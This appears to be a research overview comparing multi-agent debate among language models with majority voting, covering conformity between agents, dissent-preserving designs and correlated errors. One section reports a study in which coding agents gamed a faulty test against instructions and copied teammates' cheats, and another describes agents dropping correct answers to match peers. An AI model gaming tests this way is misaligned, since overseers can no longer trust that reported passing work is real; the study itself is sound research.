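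The proof assumes that the possible answers form a fixed list. It also assumes that the agents whose answers an agent reads hold, on average, the same belief as it does, which is natural for identical copies. Finally, it counts every answer as one ball, whatever argument comes with it. This last assumption is the contentious one, because it removes the effect of arguments, which is what debate is supposed to add. If sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, the right answer gains balls faster and belief in it rises. The theorem therefore shows that debate helps on average only when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. The flat accuracy curves suggest that, for these small models, right answers were at most slightly more persuasive.

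Debate could be much more accurate if agents kept their correct answers. Choi and colleagues built an artificial version in which an agent that gives the correct answer never changes it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy above 82%, but it requires the answer key. When they used the majority answer in place of the key, the best versions of debate reached about 76%, slightly below a plain majority vote without debate.

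A good argument should matter in the court-filing case. Suppose a model finds in only two of nine attempts that the order sets the deadline at 12 March. A majority vote would discard that finding. If nine agents discussed the case instead, the seven that missed the date could check the order and see that the other two were right. Standard exam questions seldom work like this, because there is no document for the agents to check.

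### Tests with matched budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) is the most thorough comparison of debate and repeated sampling with equal numbers of answers. It covers 23 open-weight models, most of them small. It compares a three-round debate between three copies of a model, which produces nine answers, with a majority vote over nine independent samples from the same model. Each figure in the table is an average over all 23 models.

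| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on the first three tests, but it did not beat a vote among several answers from one model. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on three of the four tests, and the vote scored higher on the common-sense test. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents had to read one another's answers in every round. It also took 1.6 times as long.

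In the transcripts, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so discussion helped on balance, which is a little more than the urn model allows. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the agents read one another's answers once, and further rounds added almost nothing. Independent samples did at least as well with the same number of answers.

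Teams of different models fared no better. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Debate lost by about one point on average, except in teams made up entirely of strong models, where it won by 0.44 points. That margin is very small, but it leaves open the possibility that debate works better for models stronger than any in this study.

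Two technical faults at first distorted the same study's comparison of debate with voting. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and for five models that reason at length, they overflowed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agents then returned empty answers that counted as wrong, which made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting. After the researchers enlarged the windows, the difference shrank to 0.06 points. On GPQA Diamond, a limit on reasoning length cut off some of the independent samples, and debate appeared to lead by 3.2 points until the researchers raised the limit. Most reported differences between debate and voting are about as large as these errors, so a lead of one or two points in a study without such checks is weak evidence that either method is better.

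Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied what happens when reading and reasoning have to share a fixed allowance of tokens. In a group of *n* agents, each has

*g* = *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m*

tokens left for its own reasoning. Here *W* is the whole allowance, *q* the length of the question, *c* a small overhead and *m* the average length of another agent's message. Take an allowance of 2,000 tokens, 200 for the question and overhead, and messages of 300 tokens. A debater in a group of five has 600 tokens left to reason with, while an independent sample has 1,800. Reading pays only if the other agents' messages add more accuracy than those 1,200 tokens of reasoning would have.

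Debate seldom beat voting when Nguyen and colleagues compared them across five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four tests. Voting did at least as well in 93% of the 980 combinations of group size and token allowance. Its lead was statistically significant in 57% of the combinations and debate's in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Voting led by 42 points with 1,200 tokens, partly because some debaters had almost no room left to reason, but by less than one point with 6,000. Leading models have far larger context windows, so for them this handicap is mostly a matter of cost. Ferreira and colleagues also found close to a tie, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents revising on their own matched or beat agents that read one another's answers.

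### Where debate comes out ahead

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found a result more favourable to debate with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test, and matched the methods on estimated computing time. Each agent had its own context, so reading the other agents' responses did not reduce its room to reason. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Voting did best with ten samples, at 68.7%, and debate did best with four agents and two rounds, at 70.0%.

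Debate leads by 13 questions in a thousand, but each score is uncertain by about three percentage points. The comparison also uses the best debate setup and the best voting setup, both chosen on the same questions used to score them. Debate has two settings to vary, the number of agents and the number of rounds, while voting has only one, so debate had more chances to score high by luck. The result is a reason to test debate on larger models, but it doesn't establish that debate beats voting.

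The study is more useful as a guide to choosing a method for a given computing budget. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to about three times the computing time of one answer. Debate became more efficient than voting only at larger budgets and with more agents than rounds, and it stopped improving at about four agents. At those larger budgets, a mixture of agents did better still, reaching 71.4%. In this method, several models write drafts, the models in the next layer each combine those drafts into a new answer, and a final model merges the results. Using a better model mattered more than any of these methods. A single answer from the 70B model beat every arrangement of Llama 3.1 8B, none of which reached 53%.

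Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, report a clearer advantage for debate on a task with pictures. The model is given a photo and a short description of a product and has to choose an attribute that the text does not state, such as the style of a neckline. On 1,610 products, a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 85.68% of the time. With ten calls per product, a vote over ten answers was right 86.69% of the time, and a debate between two agents over five rounds was right 87.91% of the time.

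The last figure, 87.91%, is too high for the method it describes. A breakdown by round in the same work shows that it combines the best round for each product category: the fifth for clothing, the second for footwear, jewellery and food, and the third for household goods. Choosing those rounds requires knowing the right answers. The reported score for two agents after exactly five rounds is 86.83%, although its category scores average about 87.2% when weighted by the number of products. With these figures, debate leads the vote by 0.1 to 0.5 points instead of 1.2.

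Debate did best in this study after two rounds, at 87.42%. It took four calls instead of ten and beat the vote by 0.7 points, or about 12 products. Discussion plausibly helps when there is a photo to examine, because one agent can point out a detail the other has missed. But two rounds was the best of the four lengths the researchers tried, and the 12-product difference might disappear with a different set of products.

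### Debating only when the answers differ

If debate repairs some answers and spoils others, a system could take a vote first and start a debate only where it is likely to help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, May 2026) tested this idea with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. It compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate in which two agents exchange answers, rebuttals and closing statements before a moderator decides. The main test, MuSiQue, had 300 questions that require the model to combine several facts. Each method could use up to 960 tokens per question, but on MuSiQue debate used much more of that allowance than voting did.

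No method was best for every model and task. On MuSiQue, debate scored 43.7% with Llama, against 40.3% for the vote, but with Ministral it scored 47.0%, against 49.0% for the vote. On school maths, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the vote to 60.7% with debate. A perfect selector, which picks a method that gets the question right whenever there is one, would have scored 57.7% with Llama on MuSiQue, 14 points above the best single method. Some of that gap is luck, since three attempts at a question are more likely to include a right answer than one attempt is, but it shows how much a good rule for starting debates might improve accuracy.

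The obvious signal is disagreement among the three votes. For Llama on MuSiQue it worked as follows:

| The three votes | Questions | Wrong votes that debate repaired | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differ, the vote is usually wrong, so debate can do little harm. When at least two agree, debate does slightly more harm than good. A rule that starts a debate only when all three differ scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method for each model. Neither gain is statistically significant. The rule saves computation, since it started a debate on only 25% of Llama's questions and 31% of Ministral's.

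The rule also misses most of the cases where debate would have helped. Of the 47 wrong votes that debate repaired, 31 were on questions where at least two votes agreed. (The abstract describes this 66% as unanimous votes, but the unanimous share in the table is 17 of 47, or 36%.) The rule misses a confident fabrication that a model repeats every time, because three matching answers look like knowledge. Hu and colleagues tried to find such cases by asking Llama why its unanimous answer might be wrong and whether to change it. Llama changed the answer in all 127 cases, right or wrong, so this check could not identify which questions needed a debate, though the wording of the prompt may have been the cause.

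### The case of Grok 4.20

Debate between agents has also reached commercial products. xAI offers developers three versions of Grok 4.20, one with reasoning, one without, and one with a multi-agent mode. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, the model set a record on AA-Omniscience with a non-hallucination rate of 78%.

The Decoder does not specify which version of Grok earned this record, so it may not be due to the agents. The article ties only the general ability score to a version, the model with reasoning enabled. Judging whether debate helped would require comparing the multi-agent version with a single Grok model on the same questions. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that a low rate doesn't require several agents.

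Many sources repeat the claim that hallucinations fell from 12% to 4.2%. This cannot be the AA-Omniscience result, which was 22%, and neither number appears in The Decoder's article. The drop would be evidence for debate only if it came from a named test in which the same model answered the same questions with and without the other agents. If the figures compare two generations of a model, better training could explain the drop just as well.

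### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have studied debate extensively, but mostly with tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies up to July 2025. They also warn against comparing results across studies, because every debate system involves about a dozen design decisions, such as what each debater reads and how the debate ends, and papers often don't report all of them.

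The comparisons with a vote share these limits. Choi, Hu and Nguyen and their colleagues worked mostly with models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. Wunderlich and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the vote in MADIAVE involved only GPT-4o, from the same year. None of these experiments included a leading model of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models deliberately, arguing that the strongest ones already answer nearly everything on standard tests correctly, which leaves debate nothing to improve. That is a sensible reason, but the results may not carry over to models that are better at recognising a sound argument.

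Almost all of the questions also had a single short answer, usually a number or a choice from a list. A user who asks for a biography or a list of court decisions needs a longer answer. Choi and colleagues also tested debate on summaries of news articles, where it changed little, but they scored the summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, not by whether the statements were true.

The two remaining tests used biographies. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that debate scored nearly eight points higher than a single agent. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the task in 2026 with 40 computer scientists. A panel of models compared every claim with a reference article, and the score was the percentage of claims the article supported, excluding those it could neither confirm nor contradict. A single agent averaged 54.6% and debate 55.6%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

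Nine independent biographies reached 64.6% when the researchers pooled all their claims and scored the pool. No reader would receive that pool as a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that pooling accounts for part of the margin. This was not a vote, which would have kept only the claims that recur in most of the nine drafts. Neither biography study tried that, so nobody has yet compared debate with a claim-by-claim vote on the kind of writing for which Du and colleagues first recommended debate.

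## Why do debating models often settle on the same wrong answer?

Debating models often settle on the same wrong answer because an agent that is right but outnumbered tends to give way, so there may be no dissent left by the final vote. Other agents' reasoning can also confuse one that had solved the problem correctly, and the vote discards a right answer that only a few agents hold. Controlling which messages each agent reads can help, but the measured gains range from nothing to more than ten points.

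### Three ways to lose a right answer

*The Cost of Consensus* measures these failures separately. Each team consisted of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B). The copies first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, every copy read the other nine copies' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning, and then answered again. The prompt warned that the others might be wrong. The team's answer was the most common one in the last round. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions on physics, maths, logic, econometrics and accounting.

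| Measure | Definition | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Modal sycophancy rate | Chance that an agent adopts the answer that was most common among its peers in the previous round | 85.5% (Qwen, MMLU-Hard) |
| Vulnerability rate | Chance that an agent whose previous answer was right now gives a wrong one | 70.0% (Ministral, GSM-Hard) |
| Oracle gap | Share of questions that at least one agent gets right, minus the share that the team gets right | 32.3 points (Ministral, GSM-Hard) |

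The 85.5% is higher than the share of agents that changed their minds, probably because it includes agents that had held the majority answer all along. On that test, Qwen's agents were right about 60% of the time and gave up only 12.9% of their right answers, so at least half of them kept the answer they had. A comparison with copies of Qwen that revised their answers alone gives clearer evidence of conformity. On average, 90.1% of the debating copies ended up on the same answer, against 81.7% of the copies working alone, yet the debating teams were right less often (60.7% against 66.7%).

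The 70.0% is Ministral's break rate on GSM-Hard, in the terms used earlier for self-critique. Its repair rate on the same test was only 10.7%, and Qwen and Llama had break rates of 6.9% and 10.9%. A limit of 350 tokens per turn may have inflated Ministral's break rate. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's answers invalid because the model ran out of space before answering, so the researchers raised it to 1,024. They kept the 350-token limit on GSM-Hard, so some of the answers counted as abandoned there may be unfinished.

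The oracle gap on MMLU-Hard is also weak evidence that any agent knew the answer, because ten agents guessing at random on a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time. The gap isn't specific to debate either. On GSM-Hard, the published figures imply a gap of 9.3 points for copies of Qwen that revised alone and 5.7 for copies that debated. Debate narrowed the gap partly by eliminating right answers, since at least one copy was right on 70.3% of questions after revising alone but on only 64.5% after debate.

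In 100 cases, a team of Ministral copies reached the right answer when its members revised alone and a wrong one when they debated. In 56 of those cases, most of the copies had been right before the debate began.

### A control with unrelated reasoning

Debate could do harm just by making the prompt longer. To test this, the researchers ran a second version in which each agent read other agents' reasoning about different problems. In a third version, agents got the same instruction to revise but saw nothing from their peers. All three versions ended with a vote among ten agents.

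| Model and test | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

The content of the messages lowered Qwen's maths score. Qwen scored 4.4 points higher after reading about other problems than after reading about the problem it had to solve. Ministral lost 27.6 points on maths in debate compared with revising alone, but it lost 17.0 of those points even when the extra text was irrelevant. Llama's debate scores did not differ reliably from its scores when revising alone. The irrelevant text is an imperfect control, because reasoning about another maths problem may contain useful steps.

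Showing each agent a random subset of messages would not solve the problem. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents followed the majority 73.4% of the time with nine peers and 69.4% with two. Stated confidence didn't help agents decide whom to believe either. After debate on MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents stated 95.1% confidence on average, and those with right answers were only 1.4 percentage points more confident than those with wrong ones.

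Token probabilities, a less direct sign of confidence, reveal flawed reasoning better in some agents than in others. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one agent argued for an essay's score and another criticised the argument. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probabilities scored 0.804 at detecting seriously flawed reasoning for the first agent but only 0.634 for the critic.

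*The Cost of Consensus* reports that a preliminary run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, produced the highest rate of following the majority, 95.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that conformity may increase with model size. But copies of a stronger model probably agree more often from the start, which would raise the rate even if none of them changed its answer to match the others.

### Why agents give way

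In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe sycophancy between agents as putting harmony ahead of the assigned task. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match the others, and a sycophantic judge repeats whatever sounds polished or confident, even if it contains serious errors. In their experiments, disagreement decreased as debates went on, and accuracy tended to fall with it.

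Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared each team's majority answer before the debate with its majority answer after two rounds. On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Seven did worse on academic questions and four on school maths. Each test used samples of 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. But a team of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every test, even though Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. The team with one agent of each kind improved on two of the three tests.

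In the transcripts, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. (Ferreira and colleagues later found the opposite across 23 models, so this depends on the models and the questions.) Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues then tried an incentive that reduces partisan bias in surveys of people. They told the agents to maximise a payoff earned for each correct answer. The agents still gave up right answers at about the same rate, and in many cases more often.

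Giving way to a majority is often sensible, though. Suppose that three agents are each right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that there is only one plausible wrong answer. The chance that a given agent is right and the other two are wrong is 0.7 × 0.3², or 6.3%. The chance that it is wrong and the other two are right is 0.3 × 0.7², or 14.7%. So when one agent disagrees with the other two, it is right only 30% of the time, and with nothing else to go on it should join the majority.

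When an agent simply adopts the majority's answer, the debate gives the same result as a vote but takes more computation. Deferring to the majority is mainly harmful when the lone dissenter can point to evidence that the others could check, such as the deadline in a court order.

Training on human approval, which teaches models to agree with users, can't be the only reason debating models conform. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, found the same tendency in base models from four families, which had not yet gone through such training, and the later training partly reduced it. Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on how the prompt presented the other agents' answers and how unanimous those answers were. Agents might therefore still conform even if a developer removed every reward for pleasing people.

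### Opinions stay put while the tone changes

Agents can argue at length about questions of opinion without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions, each with a fixed list of answers. Some committees used copies of one model, some used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and others mixed model families, combining a GPT-5.6 model with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, the speaker received an instruction to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and test the other's position. It then wrote a reply, rated how far it agreed with the argument it was answering, and stated its current choice.

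Models expressed strong agreement far more often when their instructions were friendly. Depending on the committee, they reported it in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. These ratings usually matched the models' arguments, since a separate model that read only the arguments gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases. Committees of models from different families also disagreed more openly than copies of one model. In two-member debates under hostile instructions, members of mixed-family committees said they leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies.

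Debate members selected the same option in their first and last answers in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In two-member debates, a member that strongly agreed with the other's mild objection switched options every time in same-model and same-family pairs, and 55% of the time in mixed pairs. Members that responded to such an objection with mild disagreement switched in at most 3.1% of cases.

This seems to conflict with the factual tests, where agents gave up their answers more readily. One difference is that factual questions, unlike political ones, have right answers, so an argument that is good, or merely sounds good, can give an agent a reason to switch. But Qian's models were also newer and mostly larger, and each faced one or two others instead of nine. No experiment has varied only the kind of question, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

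Qian did not measure accuracy, and these questions have no correct answers. An unchanged opinion may reflect good judgement or stubbornness. A system that uses disagreement as a warning sign should compare the agents' answers rather than the tone of their replies, since a single instruction can change the tone.

### A rejected example can still spread

Bad work can also spread between agents that never argue. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on cheating in programming tasks, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each task included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed agents not to write code around the tests and to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

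The label affected how often agents copied a cheat, but most still copied one that an automatic check had marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code instead and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated. It is hard to say how many of those 59 would have cheated anyway. In another experiment, agents with no example to copy cheated in 4 of 68 cases, but in 30 of 68 when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

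Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid also suggests that the record gives agents a working method, which would explain why even a rejected cheat has some influence. A debate transcript may have a similar effect. If a reviewer rejects an invented court decision but leaves its name in the conversation, a later agent may use it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected work would stop the spread.

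Honest objections helped when they came early. In one experiment, a chat warning about the faulty test cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Some models are also more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These were all programming tasks with a single faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

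### Assigned and sincere dissent

If agents agree too easily, an obvious remedy is assigning one of them to disagree, as human committees have long done with a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this assigned dissent with sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award and learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted the arguments, so both groups received the same ones. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case.

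An earlier study had found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to strengthen their original view instead of considering new ones. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. They varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned role. Sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that sincere disagreement stimulates people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

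Assigned dissent has some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked more slowly but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a plan from opposing assumptions. Both methods assign the dissent, so the results don't show how either compares with sincere dissent.

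These findings carry over to models only in part. In the compensation experiment, the effect depended on what participants believed about the dissenter, and a system can avoid telling its agents that a dissenting message was assigned. Assigned dissent has another weakness that does apply to models, which is that a devil's advocate objects to every draft, so its objection alone is not evidence that the draft is wrong. A different answer that an agent reached independently does give reason for doubt. Qian's hostile instructions resemble a devil's advocate, and they changed the tone far more than the answers. An assigned critic is still useful when it points to something that others can check.

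### Designs that preserve dissent

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a small controller to limit which agents read each other's messages. After every round, the system scores how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and the controller uses these scores to decide whether one agent will read the other's message. A second controller sets how much randomness goes into each agent's next answer. Both controllers learn by trial and error on practice questions with known answers, while the debating models stay unchanged.

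With Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy over plain debate by 7.0 points on four maths tests and by 8.2 on four sets of general and scientific questions, using about a third of the tokens. Stronger models also improved. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 13.3 points on maths and 6.6 on the other questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 7.3 and 6.7. In tests with Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell both when every agent read every message and when no agent read any. So the choice of messages mattered, although the control of randomness also contributed. Wu and colleagues did not report results from a vote for the Claude and Gemini models, so it is unclear whether debate was better than voting for them.

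**Masking faulty messages.** Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, remove suspect messages before the next round. They start from a simple model in which an agent that reads *N* wrong messages answers correctly with probability

e^(−α*N*)

where α measures how easily wrong messages mislead it. With α = 0.35, the probability is about 70% after one wrong message, 50% after two and 35% after three. The formula is an assumption, not a measured law, but it shows why deleting wrong messages should help.

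Wrong answers are hard to identify. In one version, the model marks each earlier answer as right, wrong or uncertain. In the other, the system keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model. This can let through an answer that is fluent but makes no sense. Marking answers changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.2 points on the three larger tests. The perplexity rule raised the score of a maths version of the same model by 9.0 points on competition problems, but lowered the score of the stronger QwQ-32B by 4.2 points on the same problems.

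*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter model to pick the messages that disagree most with one another and with the current majority answer, without judging which are right. The filter reads all the answers and the majority answer, then outputs only the numbers of the messages it picks, so the system can pass on their original wording unchanged. The agents also see the previous majority answer and a score for how uncertain each message's author was.

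The reason for dropping repeats is that they add little information. If *N* messages have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten messages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. In the court-filing case, a good filter would keep the one message that mentions 12 March and drop most of those that repeat 21 March. The risk is that it also gives prominence to dissenters who are wrong, as most lone dissenters are in the example of three agents above. Average accuracy over six tests still rose with all four small models, by 2.1 to 9.7 points compared with plain debate.

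The table compares the three designs with plain debate and with voting. Each figure is an average over several tests. The masking rows use the perplexity rule and leave out the two smallest tests.

| Design | Model | Plain debate | With the design | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting who reads whom | Qwen3-8B, maths | 65.3% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| Limiting who reads whom | Qwen3-8B, other questions | 65.5% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
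| Masking | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66.9% | 70.9% | 73.3% |
| Masking | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.3% | 50.9% | 55.1% |
| Keeping differences | Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 64.0% | 61.4% |
| Keeping differences | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Masking recovered some of what debate had lost but still did worse than a vote over six samples. *Hear Both Sides* also tested masking and found that it scored below plain debate with three of four models, including 7.5 points below with Llama. The other two designs beat the vote by 2.6 to 5.7 points in these rows. The larger gains came from the controller that chooses each agent's reading, but unlike a vote, the controller needs practice questions with known answers.

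Two further proposals change what agents are told instead of which messages they receive. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li) hides who wrote each answer, so an agent cannot favour its own earlier answer or defer to a particular peer. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) rewrites the prompts during the debate in response to how the agents interact, and reports higher accuracy than single agents and other debate systems on six reasoning tests. This result is more encouraging than the failed payoff instruction and suggests that wording can reduce conformity if the system adjusts it as the debate proceeds.

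## How much does agreement between different models prove?

Agreement between different models makes an answer more likely to be right, but by less than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. They do so even when they never see one another's work, so conformity is not the only cause of a wrong consensus. Disagreement is a more dependable warning, because at least one of two incompatible answers must be wrong.

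### A worked case

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 questions (20% of 20%). If neither model favours any of the three wrong options, they will choose the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40.

Errors are correlated when models tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. Suppose each model still gets 200 questions wrong, but both are wrong on 120 questions instead of 40, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 120.

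| Outcome per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 48 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 72 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

Correlation raises the error rate of agreed answers from about 2% to about 9%. The correlated models also agree more often, on 792 questions instead of 653, so someone who sees only the answers might think the correlated pair is more reliable.

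### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% in this example was measured in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

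Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. But a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. They may have learned the same misconceptions from much the same text. They may also make few ordinary slips, so that most of their errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. The agreement rate can't separate these explanations.

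Correlated errors reduce the value of a large panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. Nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for correlated messages. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item in the whole test.

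Choosing models from different families is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true-or-false claims. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

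*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time, as in the worked case. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces these shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. So improving the models' accuracy can reduce shared errors more than making their errors less correlated.

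The experiments fit this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them.

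Models can also agree on questions of judgement without matching human opinion. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school pupils had made mistakes in maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses human reviewers had settled on.

### Voting and the ceiling on combining models

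*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, without documents or search tools. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, and that the models collectively produce the right answers but no vote can recover them.

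Both conclusions go too far. The vote scored well above the models' average of about 0.75 and beat all but the best four of the 15 models, which a user without an answer key might not be able to identify. As with the oracle gap in debate, the 98.4% is poor evidence of collective knowledge, since 15 models guessing at random would reach 98.7%. The test does show that a vote can waste a strong model's advantage by giving weaker models' answers equal weight.

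Any system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by a router (a program that chooses which model should answer), faces a stricter limit because it fails whenever every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β, and the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. A system that looks the answer up can exceed this limit because it isn't restricted to the models' answers.

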